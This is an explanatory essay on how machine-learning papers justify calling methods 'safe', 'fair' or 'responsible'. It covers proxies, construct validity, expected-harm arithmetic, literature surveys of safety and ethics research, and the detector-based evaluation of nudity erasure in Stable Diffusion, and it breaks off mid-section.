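# "Safe", "fair" and "responsible" machine-learning methods: what the labels rest on and whether they reduce harm

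## What the labels promise and how harm reduction could be shown

Machine-learning researchers often label new methods with words from outside computing, such as "safe", "fair" or "responsible". The label usually rests on a number. For example, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) presents a way of retraining Stable Diffusion v1.4, a program that turns written prompts into images, so that it produces less nudity. Kumar and colleagues tested the original and retrained models on the 4,703 prompts of I2P ("Inappropriate Image Prompts"), a standard set for drawing out unsuitable pictures. They then checked the images with NudeNet, a small open-source detector of exposed body parts, which made 646 detections in the original model's images and 15 in those of one retrained version. They write that "lower values indicate better safety" for this count.

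The count comes from one detector and one list of prompts, but most readers will take "safety" to be about people. Whether fewer detections mean fewer people are harmed is an empirical question. The same question arises wherever a label rests on a score, as with language models that researchers call detoxified and lending or hiring software that they call fair.

### What the words mean in papers

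"Safe" has the widest range of meanings. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, finds no single concise definition. Some participants defined safety by the state of the system: a drone never hits the ceiling, a car never exceeds the speed limit. Others called a system safe if it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. Others considered the people who deal with the system, who may find it unsafe even when it meets every technical definition. According to the same report, machine-learning researchers often equate safety with robustness to altered inputs, such as a doctored photograph or a "jailbreak" prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules. For image generators, "safe" usually has the narrower meaning that the model seldom produces sexual, violent or harassing pictures.

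The participants did agree that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. A benchmark (a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule) leaves out most of that context, which makes its scores comparable but hard to interpret in terms of harm.

"Fair" usually means parity, where some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, is equal or nearly equal across groups. People disagree about which rate to equalise. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending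 in both groups. Both claims can be true. Later papers proved that if the groups reoffend at different rates, a score like COMPAS cannot have equal error rates and also have a high-risk rating mean the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were arguing about values, and that the choice between those values was hidden in the mathematics from the people with most at stake.

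"Responsible" tends to mean both safe and fair. *Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam and Akhtar, 2025) defines it as four aspects: age, gender, race and "safe". "Safe" covers harassment, sexual content and violence, and race takes the values white, Asian and black. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word to mean less sexual and violent content and less social bias in who appears in the pictures.

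Outside the image papers, "responsible" covers more. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen, 2024), a structured review of 254 papers, found only 5 that explicitly introduce aspects defining "responsible" AI. All five lists include fairness, accountability and transparency, and two include safety, so they overlap only partly with the image papers' definitions. The reviewed papers date from 2020 and 2021 and were found by searching for ethics, explanation or trust together with privacy, not for the word "responsible". Many of them may not have used the label at all, so 5 in 254 can't be read as the share of "responsible" methods that define the word. The review also found that authors often use "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy" interchangeably.

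### From concept to metric to hazard to harm

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from safety engineering to distinguish the steps between a label and a claim about harm. Researchers start with a concept, choose a metric for it, and use the metric to help spot hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to harm. Harm is an adverse effect on people once the system is in use.

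When a bank scores loan applications by computer, the concept is fairness, and the metric might be the approval rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of an advantaged group. If the bank approves 30% of the first group and 60% of the second, the ratio is 0.5. The bank needs a criterion to call this a hazard, and a common rule of thumb is that the ratio should be at least 0.8. The harm occurs later and elsewhere, when a person who would have repaid a loan is refused one and goes without the house or business it would have paid for.

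A metric can improve without any reduction in harm. The bank could raise its ratio to 0.8 by cutting the advantaged group's approvals from 60% to 37.5%, which would meet the criterion without giving a loan to anyone who lacked one before. The HONEST score, the share of a text generator's sentence completions that contain offensive content, has a similar limit. It detects a hazard that users could encounter, but it doesn't measure who read the sentences or how reading them affected those people.

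Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. They found no case where researchers had empirically traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its output, to a harm users experienced. Only about 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion. They think a component score can locate a hazard well, and that the mistake lies in how people apply and interpret it.

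### Proxies and construct validity

The step from concept to metric has the best-developed theory, which Jacobs and Wallach take from the social sciences. They call socioeconomic status, risk of crime and fairness "constructs" because researchers cannot observe them directly and have to infer them from observable stand-ins, or proxies. Using a proxy always involves an assumption. A researcher who uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status will misjudge the status of an artist with great wealth and low earnings. COMPAS uses new arrests as a proxy for new crimes, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that led to no arrest.

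Their most telling example comes from US health care, where models select patients with complex conditions for programmes of extra care. The programmes should go to those with the greatest need, but many of the models predict the cost of care, which depends on access as well as need. If two patients are equally ill and one can get only half as much treatment, that patient will cost about half as much and look about half as needy. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that Black patients made up only 18% of those one such model selected, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not in comparable health.

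Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept that its users say it measures. A score should first be reliable, which means that it gives much the same answer when nothing has changed. (One New York teacher of 26 years' experience received 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next.) Jacobs and Wallach then divide validity into seven aspects:

- Face validity: the results look plausible.
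- Content validity: the score covers the whole of the concept, and only the concept.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with other well-tested measures of the same concept.
- Discriminant validity: it does not pick up some other concept by accident.
- Predictive validity: it predicts related facts that did not go into it.
- Hypothesis validity: it supports substantive hypotheses about the concept.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using it in the world are ones that people can accept.

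Validity is a matter of degree, so no score passes or fails all this outright, but the list is useful for reading a safety claim. For content validity, 342 of the 646 nudity detections in Kumar and colleagues' baseline were feet, bellies and armpits. For convergent validity, they also tested their two main retrained versions with Q16, a classifier that looks for inappropriate images in general, from hate to self-harm. The version with 15 nudity detections had an inappropriate rate of 33.43%, while the version with 31 had a rate of 18.07%. The two metrics therefore rank the versions in opposite order, and the abstract takes its headline figure for each metric from a different version. Either both metrics measure safety and give conflicting results, or each measures something narrower than safety.

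Jacobs and Wallach also warn that people may adopt a system labeled "fair" without examining it, because they assume the label guarantees that the system is fair.

### The arithmetic of expected harm

Even a valid metric stops at the hazard. A simple product links the hazard to the harm:

expected harm = exposure × rate of hazardous outputs × chance that such an output causes harm × severity

Exposure is how many outputs people obtain or encounter in actual use over some period. The rate is the share of those outputs that are hazardous. The last two factors are the probability that a hazardous output hurts somebody and how severe the injury is when it does. The formula is a more detailed version of the EU AI Act's definition of risk, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

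A method labelled "safe" usually lowers the rate. If it cuts the rate by 90% and the other three factors stay the same, expected harm from that model also falls by 90%. But the other factors may change. Suppose a user wants one abusive image and will keep trying until the model produces it. This takes two attempts on average at a rate of one in two, and twenty at a rate of one in twenty. The user still gets the image, because a tenfold rise in exposure has offset the 90% fall in the rate.

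A method can also change the average severity of hazardous outputs, so a metric that counts them all equally can overstate or understate the reduction in harm. If 90 of 100 hazardous outputs do one unit of harm each and the other 10 do fifty units each, the total harm is 590 units. Removing the 90 mild outputs cuts the rate of hazardous outputs by 90% but the harm by about 15%, while removing the 10 severe ones cuts the rate by 10% but the harm by about 85%.

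Then there is the question of how much of the harmful use goes through the model at all. Suppose that people cause 100 harmful incidents a month with image generators, and that 30 of these involve models whose makers adopt the new method. The method cuts hazardous outputs by 90%, so the 30 incidents become 3. The other 70 go on as before. The total is now 73, a fall of 27%, and with the other factors fixed this is the most that the method can achieve at that level of adoption. Some of the frustrated users will try another model. If a third of the 27 prevented incidents happen there instead, 9 come back, and the fall shrinks to 18%. If all of them do, it shrinks to nothing. In general:

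fall in total harm = share of harmful use in adopting models × fall in the rate × share of prevented harm that does not move elsewhere

Users can easily switch to the unmodified model when it remains available for download. Switching is much harder when one company runs the only good model on its own servers, and in that case a 90% improvement in the score might reduce harm by nearly as much. The same improvement can therefore reduce harm by very different amounts in different markets, which is a reason to consider the market before dismissing the score.

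The formula treats harm as a sum over separate outputs, but a stereotype may do its damage through repetition. Rismani and colleagues note that harms often build up gradually, while researchers take many of their measurements at a single moment. The formula is probably a poor first approximation for such harms.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

An automatic score is the weakest evidence that a method reduces harm, because it covers only one factor, the rate, and only under test conditions. But it takes few resources to compute and is repeatable, and a developer who must choose between two training runs in an afternoon has little other evidence.

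The next step is human rating, in which people look at the images or read the answers and judge whether they are explicit, insulting or dangerous. This checks whether the metric measures the concept it is meant to measure. For example, a rater would not mistake an armpit for nudity. Ratings of how a system seems to its users are less reliable, because someone may think an unfair decision was fair. Rismani and colleagues often could not determine which hazard or harm these perception-based measures indicate.

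An audit of a deployed system goes further because it examines the product people use, with its filters, settings and real requests. Auditors with access to usage records can estimate exposure as well as the rate, and can see whether users try again. *Whose Safety?*, a survey by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), found that AI safety papers rarely include studies of people, audits or data from deployed systems. It also found that the abstracts of safety papers tend to name what the model does, while those of ethics papers name who is affected.

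The strongest evidence is a measured outcome with a comparison group. Researchers count what happened to people, such as refused loans among applicants who could have repaid or reports of abusive images, and compare the count with that for similar people the change did not affect. They need the comparison because outcomes change for many reasons. If reports of abuse fall by 20% in the year after a service adopts a safer model, and by 15% over the same year in comparable places where the service changed nothing, researchers can attribute roughly 5 percentage points of the fall to the safer model. Random assignment makes such an estimate more trustworthy, while a small or badly matched comparison group can make it less reliable than a careful audit. Outcome studies are also slow, and using one to measure a rare catastrophe would mean waiting for the catastrophe to happen.

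## How papers use the labels and what evidence they give

Automatic scores are the weakest of these kinds of evidence. They are also by far the most common, as two large counts of the literature show. Silva and Oduro counted papers on AI safety and AI ethics by the kind of evidence each reports, while Rismani and colleagues counted the individual measures that researchers propose.

### Safety and ethics papers at ten conferences

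Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers accepted to the main programmes of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, including NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most prestigious. Three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society. The ethics and society conferences supplied only 2.5% of the papers. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and sorted it into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or everything else. A second pass with a longer prompt removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a minor topic. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, together 9.2% of the total.

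Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total, and in 2025 safety overtook them. The two groups differ sharply in what their abstracts report:

| What the abstract reports | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
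| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Any harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

A paper can count in several rows. Fewer than 20 of the 2,182 safety papers draw on a deployed system, and fewer than 10 audit one. Ethics papers use these kinds of evidence several times as often. Most ethics abstracts mention harm to people, but only about one in twenty ethics papers uses either kind of evidence.

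How often papers mention harm to people also varies by subject. Only 2% of papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, mention it. The share is 22% for papers on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to expose its failures, and 46% for papers on auditing and outside evaluation, though there were only 13 of those. As the field grew, the share across all safety papers hardly changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25.

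### How far to trust the counts

The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts. A paper may report a human evaluation only in its body, so the true shares for studies of people, audits and deployed systems are probably higher. Silva and Oduro write that their figures describe what each field "chooses to put forward", which is useful for a study of labels because most readers see the label in the abstract. But the model sorted papers by topic, not by whether they call a method "safe", so the 2,182 papers are not a sample of methods with that label.

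The labels also vary in quality. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat the work on a sample and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.89 for the first screening, 0.70 for whether an abstract mentions harm to people, and only 0.46 for whether ethics or safety was central enough for the paper to stay in the study. The last value is low partly because most papers passed. When two raters nearly always answer "yes", much of their agreement is expected by chance, and kappa discounts it. A statistic less sensitive to this was 0.79. Silva or Oduro also reviewed the 34 disagreements on this question and sided with the original model in 29.

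The two models gave the same answer about harm to people for 85% of papers. Errors on that scale are too small to eliminate the 66-percentage-point gap between safety and ethics. The figures near 1% are less reliable because twenty misread abstracts could double them, and the agreement statistics do not cover the type of evidence. The results are enough to conclude that audits and deployment data are rare in safety abstracts, but not that audits are exactly half as common as deployment data.

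The definitions matter more than the coding errors. Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems that guards against misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because it governs when AI companies must act under their own safety policies. They class robustness in narrow vision models as reliability, partly to avoid safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. Another team used a broader definition, and of the 1,882 papers it classed as safety that also appear in this collection, Silva and Oduro's model put 27% in safety, 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning.

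The gap in mentions of harm follows partly from these definitions. The ethics class consists of research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so a high share of its abstracts is almost certain to mention harm. The coding rule for harm also excluded generic "harmful content" and catastrophic risk. A paper on stopping a chatbot from helping to make a biological weapon would therefore count as mentioning no harm to people unless it also named another harm. The 11.3% is a fair estimate of how often safety abstracts name present-day social harms, but a very poor one of how many safety researchers care about human welfare.

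### What a safety researcher could reply

A safety researcher could fairly object that the table applies one field's standards to another. Much safety work concerns systems that do not exist yet, so there are no deployments to audit or victims to interview. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), for example, says immediate safety is critical but focuses on future AI agents. On this view, tests on present models are the best evidence available. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set much of the field's technical agenda, argued that empirical work on practical problems in modern systems would probably help with both short-term and long-term risks.

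A broader review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), supports part of this. They examined 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found much work on ordinary faults of current systems. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and others dealt with deliberate attacks, poor monitoring and unsafe exploration by learning agents. They conclude that safety research extends older engineering practice and need not centre on human extinction. Their search ended in November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro record. They also excluded papers whose contributions applied only to one domain. That made sense for a review of general methods, but those papers are probably the most likely to report results measured in a hospital or a bank. The review is therefore good evidence that safety researchers work on present problems, but it provides little evidence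 about whether their work reduced harm.

The appeal to future risk is strong for loss of control but much weaker for harms that people can already suffer. In Silva and Oduro's counts, four subjects tied closely to catastrophe (controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk) account for just 28 of the 2,182 safety papers. This understates the concern with catastrophe, because they gave each paper only one main subject, and an interpretability researcher may well have catastrophe in mind. But more than a third of the papers are about red-teaming or training models to behave as intended, and many of these concern the kinds of chatbots the public already uses. Records of real use exist for those chatbots, even if companies hold them and academic teams cannot get them.

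### The argument about anti-Blackness

The theorist Sylvia Wynter argued that Western thought mistakes one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, for all of humanity. Silva and Oduro draw on this argument to go beyond their counts, concluding that AI safety repeats the mistake when it treats some harms as catastrophe and classes harms to Black people as "bias". They also follow Gebru and Torres, who trace part of the safety movement's thinking to eugenics.

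Of the 2,182 safety abstracts, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers in the collection that focus on race, only 3 use the vocabulary of safety to describe the racial harm. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the first result is partly due to their rules, which assign most work on social bias in language models to the ethics class. The second result does not depend on the class, since the model coded the vocabulary separately.

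The counts don't show what causes this pattern. An inherited picture of who counts as human would produce it, and so would an ordinary division of labour in which people who study race send their papers to fairness conferences. A reader can therefore accept the figures on evidence and reject the historical explanation, or the other way round. Several papers, framed and published as ethics, found that detoxification, toxicity filters or alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Whichever explanation is right, someone who read only the safety literature would miss some of the best evidence that a safety method can hurt people.

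### What the measures measure

Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures for assessing whether an AI system meets one of eleven ethical principles. They searched two large libraries of computing research for peer-reviewed papers that propose such measures, then added papers from reference lists and from three experts.

Most of the measures cover fairness (46%), transparency (21%), privacy (14%) or trust (11%). The other seven principles, including dignity, responsibility and non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm), account for about a tenth. A measure can assess several parts of a system. Of all the measures, 57% assess the model, 43% its output, 25% how users interact with the output and 16% the data. Fairness measures focus even more on the model and its output, with nearly nine in ten assessing at least one of them.

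Rismani and colleagues sorted the measures in the collection by type of harm and found none for violence that technology makes easier, which would include stalking or sexual abuse with synthetic images. They also found none for cultural, political or socio-economic damage to society at large. A method could therefore do well on every measure in the collection without being tested for these harms.

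The 26.9% of measures that have an explicit criterion mostly concern fairness, and few of the papers discuss where the threshold should lie. One criterion, "Good explanations should be sparse", doesn't specify how sparse. If a paper reports an improved score without a threshold, readers cannot tell whether the system went from dangerous to acceptable or from acceptable to slightly better. Rismani and colleagues accept that thresholds depend on context, and not every measure needs one. But a measure used to support the word "safe" or "fair" surely does, because those words imply that the system has met some threshold.

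The reviewers found no component score that had been traced to a harm users experienced. This is their most important result, but it has limits. The database search covered January 2017 to August 2023 and the collection closed in February 2024, so it largely predates the safety benchmarks for chatbots that appeared after ChatGPT. Because the reviewers looked in papers that propose measures, they would have missed any later study in an economics or medical journal that tested one of those measures against outcomes. Linking each measure to a type of harm also took judgement. Two researchers did this independently for the first 100 measures, and mostly one researcher did it for the rest. The result shows that people who invented measures did not validate them against harm, at least up to 2023, but not that such validation is impossible.

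### Two groups that seldom write together

One possible reason why evidence about people stays rare in safety papers is that the researchers who collect it work elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested how separate the two communities are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences, then drew a network that links any two people who have written a paper together. Of the links between authors, 83.1% joined people from the same side. (This is the team with the broader definition of safety that Silva and Oduro used for comparison.)

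The connections that do exist run through few people. Of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, 58% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, which is why Roytburg and Miller call the exchange between the fields fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, 52.9% of the chains still passed through the top 1%, so most of the concentration reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general. Better evidence for a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% in the shuffled network, a real but fairly modest difference.

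The divide may be less sharp than it appears in the co-authorship network, which includes only authors with at least two papers in the collection and omits links between people who read and cite each other without collaborating. The keyword scoring labelled 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate conferences, funding streams and university departments, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

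### Why authors use the labels

Researchers have documented the incentives around these labels much better than the motives of the people who use them. Their evidence comes from the text of papers, conference rules and affiliation records, so they have not directly observed authors deciding to call a method "safe".

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. It annotated each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence. Of the 100 papers, 68% mentioned no societal need, 17% stated a need without explaining how the work would serve it, 11% gave some explanation, and 4% made a rigorous case. Papers that mentioned real-world uses mostly did so in the introduction and seldom returned to them. Only two papers mentioned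 that the work might have negative effects.

These papers predate the boom in safety research, and the most cited papers are not typical, so the percentages are a poor guide to current work. The pattern of which claims get evidence is more durable. Birhane and colleagues point out that authors write conference papers to win the approval of reviewers from the same community. The papers give evidence of performance, which 96% of them promote as a value, because reviewers ask for it. They usually give none for a social benefit claimed in the first paragraph, and reviewers evidently accept this.

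*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) used a classifier to search the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 for sentences about values such as fairness and safety or topics such as health and misinformation. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49.0% of the flagged sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. The share from teams with a social scientist or humanist (and nobody from medicine or the natural sciences) fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The overall proportion of such sentences fluctuated without a clear trend.

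Language about social problems increasingly comes from the researchers least likely to have training in field studies or interviews, which is consistent with how rarely safety papers include such evidence. Markus and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: changing norms in computer science, a general shift from basic to applied research, and the growth of computational social science. Their classifier would flag a sentence saying that a hate-speech filter is needed as readily as one reporting whether a filter worked, so it measures attention to social problems rather than success in addressing them.

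#### Subject areas

Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, list several conference tracks for such work, including a NeurIPS area for the "Social and Economic Aspects of Machine Learning" and an ICML track for application-driven work. They say that papers in these tracks still tend to rely only on standard benchmarks, whereas papers at a smaller conference, Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence, usually offer more varied evidence. The smaller conference asks for deployed systems with measurable benefits. This suggests that authors supply outcome evidence when a conference requires it, but Kou and colleagues give no count, and the smaller conference may simply attract people who already have deployments.

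Authors who submit to a "safety" or "society" area may describe their methods in that area's terms to reach sympathetic reviewers, but this is conjecture. Testing it would require comparing how authors describe similar methods when they submit them to different areas.

#### Impact statements and checklists

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference also began to require that each paper include a statement of its broader impact on society. Critics within computing had called for this change in 2018. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) welcomed the idea but warned that the statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research, or a way to avoid rejection without review. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) noted that the requirement did not oblige authors to consult the communities that a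 technology might harm.

Later studies gave the warning some support. Markus and colleagues summarise research which found that authors often skipped the statements or wrote very little, and tended to stress benefits and pass over risks. Authors may stress benefits strategically, since they know that reviewers will read the statement. It may also be because people who work on theory often struggle to foresee distant effects, and many have had no training in doing so.

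NeurIPS has since replaced the statement with a checklist. Its first question is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions. According to the guidance, which *Affective AI Safety* (2026) reproduces, reviewers will not look favourably on a "no". The guidance lets authors state aspirational goals as motivation if they make clear that the paper does not attain them. A paper may therefore open with the harm of abusive images and then report a detector score, as long as it does not imply that the score measures the harm. A word like "safe" in the title makes that distinction less clear, and whether a reviewer objects depends on how they interpret the word.

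Another question asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. According to the guidance in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors may answer that it does not apply if they explain why, and the conference expects many papers to be foundational work with no particular application. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "no" and explains that its introduction mentions a benefit but that it does not address any negative effects. That answer is honest and seems reasonable for a statistics paper. The question asks for discussion and does not require evidence. Labelling a method "safe" or "fair" gives authors a positive impact to discuss, which might encourage them to use the label, but here too nobody has tested whether it does.

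In 2023, conferences devoted to responsible AI required less reflection on adverse effects than other conferences did. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2023) compared calls for papers and found that four such conferences had no explicit requirement to reflect on these effects, although the idea of impact statements came from their own community. Three of the four, FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, are the ethics conferences in Silva and Oduro's count. Olteanu and colleagues attribute the lack of a requirement to people often assuming that responsible-AI work is inherently beneficial. If so, authors and reviewers may take the label to mean that the question of harm has already been answered.

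Olteanu and colleagues give an example of how responsible-AI work can itself cause harm. A team that pays crowd workers to label harmful content, so that it can build a filter, exposes those workers to the content. By publishing its method, the team also encourages others to do the same. Olteanu and colleagues propose that responsible-AI papers describe the authors' standpoint, the ethical problems they met, the limits of their methods and the adverse effects that could follow publication. They concede that such statements won't solve the problem, may overload researchers and could end up repeating the prevailing view of what matters. All four are forms of reflection, so a conference could require them all and still receive no data on what happened to the people affected.

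#### Funding and sincerity

Critics mention money more often than any other motive, though it is the one they have tested least. Kou and colleagues argue that claims of social benefit help researchers win grants, recognition and citations, and that nobody holds them to account if the benefit never arrives. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of highly cited papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19, and that 79% of the later papers had some corporate tie through funding or affiliation. But 68% of the papers in the same study mentioned no societal need, so companies were evidently willing to back research that made no social claim. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) tracks the values that computer scientists express, but leaves comparing them with funding sources to future work.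 Knowing a funder's interests is also not enough to predict a paper's conclusions. Google paid for Rismani and colleagues' review, and two of its authors work there, yet it is among the harshest assessments of current measures.

The simplest explanation is that many authors mean what they write. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that support for giving safety more priority had grown significantly since 2016, when 47% of respondents to a similar survey favoured it. Different definitions of safety may explain part of the rise. A researcher can also have both sincere concern and career incentives, and either would produce the papers counted. Someone who worries about abusive images but has access only to a model and a detector will report the detector's results.

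### Who should supply the evidence

Defenders of present practice can argue that other people should gather outcome evidence, a case Kou and colleagues set out before attacking it. On this view, machine-learning researchers build general methods, have no training in social research, and often cannot know who will use a method or for what. If they had to prove social benefit before publishing, useful basic work might never appear.

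Kou and colleagues answer that there is a middle ground between doing everything and doing nothing, and that outside pressure can improve science. In the 1980s, AIDS activists objected to clinical trials that used uniform groups of patients, and researchers responded by developing a second kind of trial closer to ordinary medical practice. The comparison works best for methods aimed at a particular harm. Patients in a trial can say what they need, and so can victims of the sexual images that a filter is meant to block. A general technique for making classifiers robust has no comparable group, so its developers have a better case for leaving outcomes to the people who deploy it. Kou and colleagues also admit that nobody yet knows how to trace a single claim in a paper to a concrete harm, but they don't accept this as a reason to stop trying.

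Kou and colleagues reject the idea of dropping social claims from papers, because reviewers, funders and the public would still infer a benefit. Their objection has less force if authors keep the claim but name what they measured. For example, the description "fewer detections of exposed body parts on one set of prompts" leaves a reader much less to infer than "safe".

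## Removing nudity from image generators: what the detector rates measure

Concept erasure means changing an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Researchers have erased painters' styles, celebrities' faces and cartoon characters this way, but papers that present erasure as a safety measure often start with nudity. Their main evidence is how much nudity an automatic detector counts in the generated images. That count depends on the prompts, the detector, its settings and which body parts the researchers treat as nudity, all of which vary between papers.

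### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to predict the noise in a picture. During training, its developers add random noise to a captioned picture, and the network tries to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They repeat this with a vast number of pictures and with amounts of noise ranging from a light speckle to pure static. To make a new picture, the program starts with static and removes part of the noise the network predicts, repeating this for a few dozen rounds until a picture emerges. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end.

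The prompt steers the process through a technique called classifier-free guidance. In each round the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with a blank prompt. The difference between them is the prompt's pull on the picture, and the program exaggerates it:

guided prediction = blank prediction + w × (prompt prediction − blank prediction)

The number w, called the guidance scale, is often 7.5. If the blank prediction at one point in the picture is 2 and the prompt prediction is 3, the pull is 1 and the guided prediction is 2 + 7.5 × 1 = 9.5. A higher w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

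### Two early methods

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the network alone and changes this sum. The network makes a third prediction, for a text that names unwanted concepts, and the program subtracts their pull. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the rule in roughly this form:

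safe prediction = guided prediction − γ × (unwanted prediction − blank prediction)

The factor γ is positive only where the picture is heading towards the unwanted concepts, and zero elsewhere. If the unwanted prediction in the example is 4, its pull is 2, and with γ = 3 the safe prediction is 9.5 − 3 × 2 = 3.5. The usual list of unwanted concepts has 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "vandalism". SLD comes in several strengths. In common settings, the medium version starts subtracting after ten rounds, while the strong version starts after seven and subtracts more.

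The other early method, ESD, retrains the network. It comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). The researcher keeps a frozen copy of the original network and asks it for two predictions, one for the word "nudity" and one for a blank prompt. The network in training then learns to respond to "nudity" with a new target:

target = blank prediction − η × (nudity prediction − blank prediction)

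If the frozen copy predicts 2 for the blank prompt and 5 for "nudity", the word shifts the prediction by 3. With η = 1 the target is 2 − 3 = −1, so the network learns to shift its prediction by the same amount away from nudity. After retraining, the researcher can discard the frozen copy, and the retrained network makes pictures at its normal speed. The ESD-x variant changes only the layers that combine the prompt with the picture, and ESD-u changes the others.

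Many later methods build on one of these two ideas. Some use a formula to edit the weights in a couple of seconds, and others train on example pictures of what to remove or what to put in its place.

### How the papers word their claims

Schramowski and colleagues put "safe" in the name of their method, and their paper's subtitle describes its effect on pictures as mitigating "inappropriate degeneration". *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* also describes an effect on pictures. It claims that removing nudity from a model partly "reduces the inappropriateness" of its pictures in other categories, such as hate and violence.

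Several papers from 2026 go beyond detector rates and mention real-world safety or harm. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleErasure*, write that their method "may contribute to safer deployment of generative models in real-world applications". Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, say their work is "motivated by harm reduction". Kil and colleagues begin by saying that unsafe images cause "real-world harm". These statements are hedged or describe motives, and none of the three teams claims to have measured harm. Wang and colleagues note in the same passage that their work involved no human subjects.

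### The standard test

I2P, the usual prompt set, contains prompts written by real users. Its makers searched Lexica, a website of generated pictures and their prompts, for 26 words and phrases associated with unsuitable content. They took the first 250 results for each and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts. Some researchers use all of them, while others use only the 931 labelled "sexual".

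The researcher makes one picture per prompt with the original model and one with the altered model, usually from the same starting noise. NudeNet then draws a box around each exposed body part it recognises and gives the box a confidence between 0 and 1. The researcher counts the boxes whose confidence meets a chosen threshold. Some papers report the number of boxes and others the number of pictures with at least one box, and the two can differ a good deal. Wang and colleagues report 182 detections for their method on the 931 prompts, and report that 9.99% of its pictures, or 93, still contained nudity.

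To compare methods, researchers often convert the counts into an erasure proportion:

erasure proportion = (N before − N after) / N before

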